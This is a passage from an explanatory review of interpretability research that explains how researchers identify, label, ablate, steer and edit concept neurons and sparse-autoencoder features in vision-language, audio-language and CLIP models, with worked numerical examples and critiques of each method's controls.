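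Suppose that 20 of a neuron's examples are active only for the picture, 5 only for the text, 15 for both and 10 for neither. Its probabilities are 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, so the method labels it visual, although nearly a third of its examples are multimodal. Such mixed cases are common. These are the shares of neurons that had a probability above 80% for one type:

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
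|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Textual | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |

In both models, more than two-thirds of the neurons had no clear type. The types also depend on the chosen thresholds, and stricter ones would have moved neurons from one type to another.

The rule counts active tokens without checking whether the picture and the text activate the neuron for the same reason. Xu and colleagues found in examples that the concepts usually matched, as in a neuron for aeroplanes and airports. They also found a multimodal neuron that responded to both doughnuts and carrots. Zeroing that neuron to remove one concept would also affect the other.

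The researchers used GPT-4o instead of human labellers to describe what each neuron detects, based on the neuron's top examples. GPT-4o used this description to predict the neuron's activations on text, and Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines a described object in a picture, used it to predict activations on picture tokens. The correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.235 for LLaVA's multimodal neurons, where 1 would be a perfect match. A short label such as "things related to airplanes" therefore leaves out most of what these neurons do.

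The clearest multimodal neurons were more common in the upper layers of both models, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues had found theirs mainly in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The studies used different models and different criteria, and a neuron in a lower layer can have a large effect on a caption without meeting the thresholds for both pictures and text.

Xu and colleagues did not remove the multimodal neurons, so their sorting shows what activates these neurons but not what depends on them. They removed only the neurons they classed as unknown, which are weakly active on both pictures and text. Removing the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be of this type lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 58.9%, so even neurons that seem to do very little can matter to a model. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy to 54.3%.

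### Sound and text in three audio-language models

Lin and colleagues (October 2026) combined both approaches. They selected neurons by their activations on sound and on text, then steered and zeroed them to see the effect. They tested three models that pair an audio encoder with a language model: Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. The models had to recognise which of nine animals made a sound, or a speaker's emotion (five labels), language (eight) or gender (two). This gave 24 labels, and 72 combinations of label and model. Each of the four tasks had 500 recordings with multiple-choice questions. For the text, the researchers wrote five sentences per label, such as "The speaker feels angry."

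They averaged each neuron's activation over all the recordings with a given label, and separately over the sentences. Ranking neurons by this average would favour those that are active on every input, so the researchers subtracted the average for the other labels. They call the result distinctiveness:

*s*(*c*) = *μ*(*c*) − the mean of *μ*(*c*′) over all other labels *c*′ in the task

Here *μ*(*c*) is the neuron's average activation for label *c*. A neuron that averages 9 for every emotion has a distinctiveness of zero for anger, despite its high activation. One that averages 3 for anger and 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the other four emotions has a distinctiveness of 3 − 1 = 2.

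To compare sound with text, the researchers listed the 100 or 200 most distinctive neurons for each label in the recordings, and the same number in the sentences. They call neurons that appear on both lists cross-modal concept neurons. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number of different neurons across the two lists. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, the overlap was 0.174, or about 30 shared neurons from two lists of 100. Two random lists of that length would usually share none, because the model has 530,432 neurons.

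Lists for different labels also overlapped, though less. The overlap between recordings of one emotion and sentences about another was 0.113, or about 20 neurons, so roughly two-thirds of the overlap for matching emotions does not depend on the labels matching. The difference was clearer for animal sounds, at 0.245 for matching labels and 0.093 for others. Matching labels had significantly more overlap in all nine combinations of model and task that the researchers could test this way. They could not test gender because its two labels allow too few alternative pairings.

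Earlier evidence that such models represent sound and text in a common space relied on the cosine similarity of whole vectors. Lin and colleagues found only a weak match by that measure. They compared every label's vector for sound with every label's vector for text and calculated how much of the variation in similarity depended on whether the labels matched. The share was below 2% for emotion, gender and language in every model, and at most 9.7% for animal sounds. When they used the overlap of neuron lists instead, the share rose to between 9% and 92%.

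Comparing whole activation vectors hides the match because neurons unrelated to the label dominate them. Suppose one neuron always has an activation of 20 for sound, another always has 20 for text, and a third has 3 for anger in either form. An angry recording gives (20, 0, 3) and a sentence about anger gives (0, 20, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.02, although the anger neuron has the same activation in both.

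In CLIP, Goh and colleagues had reduced the influence of unrelated activations by subtracting an average from whole vectors. Lin and colleagues subtracted an average to produce their neuron lists, but not to calculate their cosine figures. Some of the advantage of the neuron lists may therefore come from subtracting the average rather than from looking at individual neurons.

The steering test used a direction computed only from text. If a neuron's activation averages 4 on sentences about happy speakers and 1 on sentences about sad ones, a steering strength of 2 adds 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 to that activation while the model processes a sad recording. The researchers did this for all the cross-modal neurons of the target label and counted how often the model chose that label. They compared the result with that of steering five random sets of the same number of neurons.

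Steering the cross-modal neurons raised the rate significantly more than steering the random sets for 42 of the 72 labels: 18 of 24 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. It worked best for emotions (13 of 15 labels) and less well for animal sounds (12 of 27). In one of the strongest cases, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for 100% of silent recordings, compared with 20% without steering and 45% with the best random set. Steering random neurons can evidently change the answer too, so the 100% means little without that comparison.

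The steering result shows that a change defined by sentences can alter what a model recognises in sound. At the highest strength, however, between 7.9% and 16.4% of responses no longer contained a valid answer, compared with at most 4.4% when random neurons were steered. Because steering can force an answer through neurons that the model hardly uses on its own, the researchers also had to test what happens without those neurons.

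They zeroed the cross-modal neurons of all the labels in a task together and repeated this with longer and longer lists. For each task, they noted how many neurons they had to zero before accuracy fell by more than 10% and stayed down. They did the same for the other three tasks. The table gives the number for the target task first, then the number for the others:

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
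|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the target task failed before the others. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it failed after the researchers zeroed 0.24% to 0.72% of the neurons, depending on the task. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is weak because the target task failed first in only 39% of resamples of the test questions. Zeroing the cross-modal neurons did about as much damage as zeroing the neurons most specific to sound, which suggests the models use the shared neurons to recognise what is in the audio.

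The text sentences contained the label itself, so the neurons might have responded to the word "angry" rather than to anger. To test this, the researchers replaced the emotion words with synonyms such as "furious" and selected the neurons again for Qwen2.5-Omni. The new lists overlapped with the old ones by a little over 0.5 on average, and zeroing the newly selected neurons lowered accuracy almost as much as zeroing the original ones. For this model and task, the neurons seem to respond to the emotion rather than to one word.

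This check also shows that the zeroing had side effects. With the original lists, accuracy on emotions fell by 8.7% to 18.6%, depending on list length, and accuracy on the other tasks fell by 3.7% to 7.4%. The main test does not count losses below its 10% threshold, so the other tasks could have been harmed even when the target task failed first.

According to the researchers, DeSTA2.5-Audio probably had poor results on language because it receives a written transcript of any speech as well as the sound. Every recording in the language task had a transcript in the language spoken, so the model could identify the language from the text even after the researchers had steered or zeroed the neurons for sound. Editing out an unwanted association could fail for the same reason if the model has another route to it.

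The transcript cannot explain the result for animal sounds, because 94% of those recordings had an empty transcript. DeSTA2.5-Audio also has a frozen language model, which comes from the Llama family instead of Qwen. Lin and colleagues could not separate these causes with only three models. Freezing alone does not prevent such neurons from mattering, since GPT-J was also frozen and its captions lost their nouns when Schwettmann and colleagues zeroed the high-scoring neurons.

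None of these interventions removed a link between two concepts. Zeroing the gender neurons made the models worse at recognising a speaker's gender. To stop them from associating a woman's voice with a certain job, an editor would want them to keep recognising the voice and change only what they infer from it. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer* (Pan et al., 2023) addresses editing directly.

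### Neurons shared for reasoning in general

A neuron can be active for both text and pictures without representing any particular concept. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that both text-only and vision-language models use to solve problems. They gave each model problems along with its own worked solutions, using school mathematics for the text models and geometry with diagrams for the vision-language models.

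The researchers counted units in the attention layers as neurons, as well as those in the feed-forward layers. They considered a neuron active if removing it changed the output by more than a set amount on every problem. To save time, they measured the change at the neuron's own layer instead of at the end of the model. They considered neurons shared if they were active in both models.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, shared 4,703 neurons, or 74.5% of those that counted as active in either model. In four other pairs, the share ranged from 48.0% to 71.5%. Most of the shared neurons were attention keys, which help determine which tokens the model draws information from. The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so some of the overlap may come from their common origin rather than from similarity between solving problems with and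 without pictures.

Cui and colleagues then zeroed the shared neurons in three vision-language models, and every score on every test fell to zero. Zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers and modules did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, it lowered one score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 48.8 to 36.4.

The researchers conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for multi-step reasoning and specific to it. The scores of zero support the first claim but count against the second. One of the tests, POPE, asks only yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so a model that guessed would get some right. A score of zero suggests that the models no longer produced usable answers at all, in which case the test cannot show whether they had lost the ability to reason specifically.

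Cui and colleagues also multiplied the activations of single shared neurons to see which words became more frequent. Many of these words were mathematical, such as numbers or "cube", but for some neurons they were punctuation marks or common words such as "the". They also moved the weights of the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B part of the way towards those of the mathematics model. Another of its MathVista scores rose from 37.5 to 42.1, and its POPE score hardly changed, from 86.2 to 86.5. Small changes to these neurons can therefore improve the model, even though removing them severely harms it.

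The selection rule helps explain the collapse. It requires a large effect on every problem, so it favours neurons that the model relies on whatever the subject. Selecting by distinctiveness does the opposite, because a neuron that is equally active for every label scores zero. Removing a single association requires a rule of this second kind, since removing a neuron that matters for every input also damages unrelated abilities.

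## How do researchers find a concept's neurons and check what they do?

Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and name the neuron after what those inputs have in common. They then change the neuron's activation and see what happens to the model's output. They need this second step to find out whether the model uses the neuron for that concept, because the name describes only what the neuron responds to.

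### Naming neurons automatically

Goh and colleagues named neurons by looking at pictures, with the help of faceted visualisation, but nobody can do this for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a large model. Early automatic methods could choose only from a fixed set of concepts that people had marked by hand in a collection of pictures. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided the hand-marking by using CLIP to estimate what each picture shows.

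Their method runs unlabelled pictures through the network under study and records a neuron's activation on each one. CLIP then scores how well each picture fits each of 20,000 common English words. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best match its activations across the pictures. Suppose a neuron's activations on three pictures are 9, 1 and 0. If CLIP scores the pictures 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 for "wedding", and 0.11, 0.31 and 0.12 for "dog", the label is "wedding".

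Such labels are hard to score because nobody knows the correct label for a neuron in the middle of a network. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how similar each label was to the category's name, with 1 as a perfect match. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a rival method, MILAN. These scores came from CLIP's own text encoder, which might favour a method based on CLIP, but CLIP-Dissect also scored higher with a separate text encoder (0.53 compared with 0.28).

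Neurons in the last layer are easier to name than most, because training assigns each of them a category. For 500 random neurons, people judged the descriptions a good match 65.5% of the time on average. CLIP also has unwanted associations. If it links mosques with terrorism, it could give a label about terrorism to a neuron that responds only to mosques.

MILAN writes a phrase instead of choosing a word. To train it, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, took about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and found the 15 pictures that activated each neuron most. They masked everything except the regions where the neuron was active, and asked three people per neuron to describe what the regions had in common. For a new neuron, MILAN looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

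log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 × log *p*(*d*)

Here *E* is the set of 15 masked pictures, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron at all. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose *p*(*d* | *E*) and *p*(*d*) are both 0.05 for "grass", but 0.04 and 0.001 for "grass near animals". "Grass" would score higher on the first term alone, but with the full formula it scores −2.40 and "grass near animals" scores −1.84, so the longer description is selected.

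Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN by how closely its phrases agreed with human descriptions of the same pictures. A phrase and a human description could agree but both be wrong about the neuron. Some phrases also missed what people saw, such as "athletes" for a neuron whose highlighted regions showed the crowd.

Labels can still be useful for finding neurons. Hernandez and colleagues searched for words such as "face" and "eyes" in the neuron labels of 12 classifiers trained on pictures with blurred faces. After checking the results by hand, they found 142 neurons that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on unblurred pictures. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female or Asian faces, so blurring had not stopped the models from learning such distinctions.

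*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that tests its guesses about what a neuron detects before labeling it. A vision-language model, GPT-4V, writes small programs to fetch the pictures that activate the neuron most, generate new pictures or edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation. If a neuron seems to detect bow ties, MAIA can replace the bow tie in a picture with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls.

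The researchers scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on new pictures. Another language model, GPT-4, wrote prompts for pictures that, according to the label, should or should not activate the neuron, and an image generator made the pictures. This is a better test than agreement with human descriptions, because a label that fits the neuron's most activating pictures but misses what they have in common that activates it will predict badly. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three models tested, and often as well as human experts' labels.

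The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons with known triggers. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to an expert's in 53%. The artificial neurons detected only simple concepts, so real ones may be harder to describe. MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few pictures or looked mainly for evidence that supported its first guess. The researchers still recommend human supervision.

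Later systems have kept the approach. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent built on MAIA's tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA, limited to 25 rounds of experiments, to label visual concepts. A better agent may not be enough if short labels cannot capture what a neuron does, as the poor predictions from Xu and colleagues' descriptions suggest. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that language models' explanations of neurons in other language models score much worse as the studied model grows.

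### Why the strongest examples mislead

MILAN relies entirely on a neuron's strongest examples, and MAIA often starts with them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tested how far researchers can trust such examples. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. They collected the ten sentences that activated a neuron most in each of four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

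The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly in the Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events on a particular date, and in the novels, they described someone taking out an object such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the others.

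Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 numbers. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples therefore doesn't show that the neuron is more special than a random direction.

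The researchers attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so a neuron's top-activating sentences often share a topic, and each collection occupies its own region of the vector space. Suppose a neuron outputs the first number of a two-number vector. The sentences with the highest first number might be questions about songs at (5, 8) in one collection and dated events at (5, −8) in another. The neuron outputs 5 for both, so its concept will appear to be songs in the first collection and dated events in the second.

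Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test a neuron on several datasets. The neurons they studied were entries in BERT's final vector, which do not pass through a function such as ReLU, so the problem may be milder in feed-forward layers. Even so, a finding that every neuron has a pattern, such as that of Geva and colleagues, would be more informative if researchers also counted how many random directions have one.

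Linear probes need a comparison too, because a probe can learn a task from its training examples even if the model does not represent the concept. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, mentions Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well on these, its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents the concept.

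### Response, necessity and sufficiency

When researchers say they have found the neuron for horses, they can mean that the neuron responds to horses, that the model needs it to recognise horses, or that raising its activation is enough to make the model report a horse. These claims are independent, so each needs its own test.

Suppose a model answers "horse" when its neurons add at least 3 to the score for that word, and two neurons that respond to horses add 4 each. Zeroing one leaves 4, so the model still answers "horse" without it. On a blank picture, raising that neuron to its usual level for horses adds 4, which is enough to produce the answer. If each neuron added only 2, the model would need both to answer "horse", and raising one alone would not be enough. A third neuron might respond to every horse but add nothing to the score.

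To test whether a neuron responds to a concept, researchers compare its activations on inputs with and without that concept, including inputs they did not use to choose the neuron's label. They should also look at weak activations, since Goh and colleagues found the East Africa neuron's link with ethnicity only in examples that activated it less strongly.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the neuron. It can miss a neuron that matters if another one does the same work, as in the example with two neurons that add 4 each. It can also make a neuron look important for a concept when the model depends on it for everything, as was probably the case for the shared neurons that Cui and colleagues zeroed. The replacement value also affects the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a neuron's activation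 with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero in networks trained on small photographs.

Researchers test sufficiency by raising the neurons' activation on an input that does not contain the concept. Goh and colleagues did this for emotion neurons on blank pictures, and Lin and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Omni detect happiness in silent recordings. Hernandez and colleagues cite earlier work by Bau and colleagues that identified neurons that can make an image generator draw particular objects. The test can mislead if the new activation is far above anything the neuron reaches on its own, because the model may then react in ways it never does in normal use.

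Researchers also disagree about what a successful intervention proves. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods that replace part of a model's activations can create the illusion of having found a concept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

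### Do selective neurons matter more?

It seems natural that a neuron which responds to only one category should matter more than one which responds a little to many. Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet pictures. They measured selectivity as

(*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest)

where *μ*max is the neuron's average activation for its strongest category and *μ*rest is its average over all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

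They then zeroed the units one at a time and measured how much each removal hurt the network's overall performance. For digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

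This is good evidence against using selectivity to rank neurons by overall importance, but it does not show that selective neurons are useless for recognising their own category. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so if removing a neuron left the model unable to recognise one of them, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. An editor who wants to remove one association cares about such narrow effects. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for whole categories, and said the result might not apply to features such as stripes or text.

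Later results suggest that a classifier's accuracy depends more on neurons for some kinds of concepts than for others. Hernandez and colleagues zeroed the neurons of an ImageNet classifier in an order based on their MILAN labels. Compared with random orders, accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose labels combined unrelated things, such as dog faces and cupcakes.

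### Why an ablation needs a random control

Removing neurons usually harms a model somewhat, whichever ones they are, so researchers need to remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, made this comparison in two vision-language models, using 12,000 photographs and four tasks: answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, writing a caption and finding the caption that matches it.

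The researchers first identified which attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, mattered most to the task. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and kept the heads whose replacement hurt performance most. They then calculated how much each feed-forward neuron pushed the model towards the correct answer, and scored the neuron by how much this contribution fell when they disrupted those heads. A neuron whose contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3 scores 0.5, and one whose contribution stays at 0.8 scores zero. Finally, they removed the 1% of neurons with the highest scores and compared the effect with that of removing 1% chosen in other ways.

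The table shows the drop in accuracy on questions about pictures, as a share of the original accuracy. It leaves out the text-reading task because three of the rankings have identical results on that task in both models, which is probably a copying error.

| Neurons removed | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| Most often active | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Highest average activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
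| Chosen by Wang and colleagues' method | 27.30% | 36.50% |

The random row shows that removing 1% of the neurons does little damage, so the larger losses must depend on which neurons the researchers chose. However, LLaVA lost less accuracy without the neurons that Xu and colleagues classed as unknown than without random ones.

Even if removing the chosen neurons hurts a task much more than removing random ones, the chosen neurons may also serve other tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed smaller groups, removing neurons shared between tasks usually did more damage than removing neurons specific to one. Removing the whole set to change one ability would therefore probably damage others. The random neurons should also come from the same layers as the chosen ones, because depth affects the damage. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in early layers did the most damage.

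Experiments that raise activations need the same control. Wang and colleagues learned a separate scaling factor for each neuron in the most important group, which raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.2% to 67.3%. Doing the same for random neurons gave 65.3%. This shows that scaling the chosen neurons can improve an ability the model already has, but not that those neurons are sufficient for it.

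Researchers can also use labels to choose neurons, and a fair control repeats the same procedure without the labels. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that often had the correct category written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random category names. Deleting 13 neurons whose labels mentioned text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When they ranked all the neurons in the same way but ignored the labels, the gain was below one point. They had used the test pictures to decide when to stop deleting. When they did not, the gain from using labels was 3.1 points.

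Rott Shaham and colleagues tried a similar selection on a classifier that had learned to associate dog breeds with backgrounds. MAIA chose 22 of 50 final-layer neurons that seemed to recognise a breed on any background. A new classifier using only these neurons scored 83.7% when the backgrounds changed, compared with 77.9% for one using all 50 and 70.5% for one using 22 random neurons.

### Judging a claim to have located a concept

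- Did the researchers test the label on new inputs, from more than one dataset and at weak as well as strong activations?
- Would a random direction have produced an equally convincing set of top examples?
- Does the claim concern response, necessity or sufficiency, and did the researchers run the test for that one?
- Did removing the neurons do more damage than removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers?
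- Did the researchers measure the damage to the concept itself, and separately to related and unrelated concepts?
- If they raised activations, did they stay within the neurons' normal range and compare the result with raising random neurons?

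## Is a single neuron the right unit to edit?

A single neuron is usually a poor unit to edit, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and most concepts involve many neurons. For example, Xu and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots, so zeroing it would affect both. Researchers have therefore looked for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each stand for one concept. The features they find tend to mix fewer unrelated concepts than neurons do, but current methods miss some concepts and split others across several features. In recent tests, much simpler methods steered models about as well as features did, or better.

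### Three concepts in two neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*).

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent gulls, pianos and taxis. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

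- gull: (1, 0)
- piano: (−0.5, 0.87)
- taxi: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the products and applies ReLU. A picture of a piano produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The sum is 1 for the piano and −0.5 for each of the other two objects, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zero. The model can therefore recognise any of the three objects with only two neurons.

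The objects interfere with each other when they appear together. The vectors for a gull and a piano add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the model detects each object at only half strength. All three vectors add up to (0, 0), so the model detects nothing. This interference is the drawback of superposition, and it is low only if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

Now suppose an editor wants to remove the piano. The table shows how strongly the model detects each object, in a picture that contains nothing else, after different edits:

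| Edit | Gull | Piano | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero the first neuron | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Zero the second neuron | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Remove the piano's direction | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Zeroing the second neuron leaves pianos and taxis with the same activations, (−0.5, 0), so the model can no longer tell them apart. Removing the piano's direction works better, but it weakens the other two concepts by a quarter. It also leaves the gull at (0.75, 0.43) and the taxi at (−0.75, −0.43), which are opposites. In a picture with both, their activations now cancel and the model detects neither, whereas it detected each at half strength before the edit. Testing on pictures with one object each would not reveal this.

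The cleanest edit would subtract only the piano's contribution to each picture's activations. If a picture of a gull and a piano produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), subtracting the piano's (−0.5, 0.87) leaves (1, 0), the activations for the gull alone. Activations for pictures without a piano would not change. The editor would have to know how much each concept contributes to each picture's activations, but two activations are not enough to work out three unknown amounts unless most of them are zero.

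Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allow a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. So the overlap between any two concepts can be much smaller than in this example.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in training. They trained small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

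A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. If the layer stored only the gull and the piano, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons would respond to both objects. But the two directions would be at right angles, so an editor could remove either one without affecting the other. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction and treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

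### What one CLIP neuron contributes

Gandelsman and colleagues provide evidence on how real neurons mix concepts, using a version of CLIP whose image side is a 12-layer transformer. A neuron's direct effect on the picture's final vector, through the residual stream alone, hardly varies from picture to picture, and most of the direct effects in CLIP come from late attention heads. The neuron's indirect effect is the total change in the output when researchers replace its activation with an average. This change is often misleadingly small, because other neurons represent the same concept and later parts of the model make up for the loss.

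The researchers therefore calculated what they call the second-order effect, which a neuron has through the attention heads in later layers. It is the sum, over all these heads *h* and all positions *i* in the picture, of

*p*(*i*) × *a*(*h*, *i*) × *P W*(*h*) *v*

Here *p*(*i*) is the neuron's activation at position *i*, and *a*(*h*, *i*) is the share of head *h*'s attention that goes to that position when the head updates the vector for the whole picture. The rest is a fixed vector for each head, the product of the neuron's value vector *v*, the head's weights *W*(*h*) and the table *P* that produces CLIP's output. If the neuron's activation is 2 at some position and a head gives that position 0.3 of its attention, the neuron contributes 0.6 times that head's fixed vector.

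The effects were largest in layers 8 to 10. Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. Replacing the indirect effects instead reduced it to 52.3%, which suggests that the rest of the model had partly compensated.

The finding that each neuron matters for less than 2% of pictures comes from a further test. For all pictures except those where a neuron's effect was largest, the researchers replaced that effect with its average, and accuracy hardly changed. Replacing only the 100 largest effects per neuron lowered accuracy a lot.

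When a neuron has a large effect, that effect also points in roughly the same direction from picture to picture. Because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate this direction. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the four most important words in the sum were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The pictures on which the neuron had its largest effects showed both boats and cars. Zeroing this neuron to weaken a link with yachts would therefore weaken the evidence for some cars too.

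The approximation needed 128 words or descriptions per neuron to bring CLIP close to its original accuracy. Most random directions would probably need a long list as well, so this does not mean that each neuron represents 128 concepts.

To test whether the mixed concepts affect how CLIP classifies images, Gandelsman and colleagues used them to fool the model. They looked for words that the neurons tied to the wrong category, and had an image generator combine the things they named with an object from the right category. CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures made this way for deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, the method succeeded only 5.3 to 8.0 times per 100, still more often than any of the comparison methods. The neurons do create accidental links between concepts, but most of the pictures did not fool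 CLIP.

Their formula leaves out how a neuron changes the attention patterns of later heads and how neurons affect one another, either of which an edit could disturb.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder tries to work out how much each concept contributes to an activation vector. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic that also takes pictures. Their version rebuilds an activation vector *x* as

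*x̂* = *b* + the sum over all features *i* of *f*(*i*) × *d*(*i*)

where *b* is a fixed vector, *d*(*i*) is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*(*i*) is the feature's activation. An encoder calculates *f*(*i*) by multiplying *x* by a learned list of weights, adding a constant and applying ReLU. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × the sum over all features of *f*(*i*) × |*d*(*i*)|

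The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and the constant *λ* sets how much it counts.

The penalty pushes the features towards single concepts. In the example with two neurons, a picture of a piano produces (−0.5, 0.87). A feature along the piano's direction can rebuild this with an activation of 1, for a penalty of *λ*. Two features along the neurons' axes would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37*λ*. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the piano feature because its penalty is lower.

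To edit a concept, researchers run the encoder, change one feature's activation, rebuild the vector and put it back into the model. Removing a feature has no effect on inputs where it is inactive, which is what the editor in the example needed.

### Are features cleaner than neurons?

Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also responded to pictures of it. The researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text, so the match between text and pictures must come from the language model. They report many such multimodal features but don't give their share of the total.

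They also compared features with the neurons in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features they checked in the smallest autoencoder, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so the autoencoder had not simply rediscovered neurons. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

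Changing a feature's activation changed what the model wrote. When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a feature for errors in code to a large negative value, the model ignored a bug and predicted the output of a correct program. Both activations are far outside the normal range, so the model may not rely on the features this way in ordinary use.

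Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured cleanness in CLIP. Their monosemanticity score is high if the pictures that activate a unit resemble one another. A separate image model, DINOv2, gives the similarity *s*(*n*, *m*) of each pair of pictures, and the unit's activations *a*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine how much the pair counts:

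score = sum of *a*(*n*) × *a*(*m*) × *s*(*n*, *m*) / sum of *a*(*n*) × *a*(*m*)

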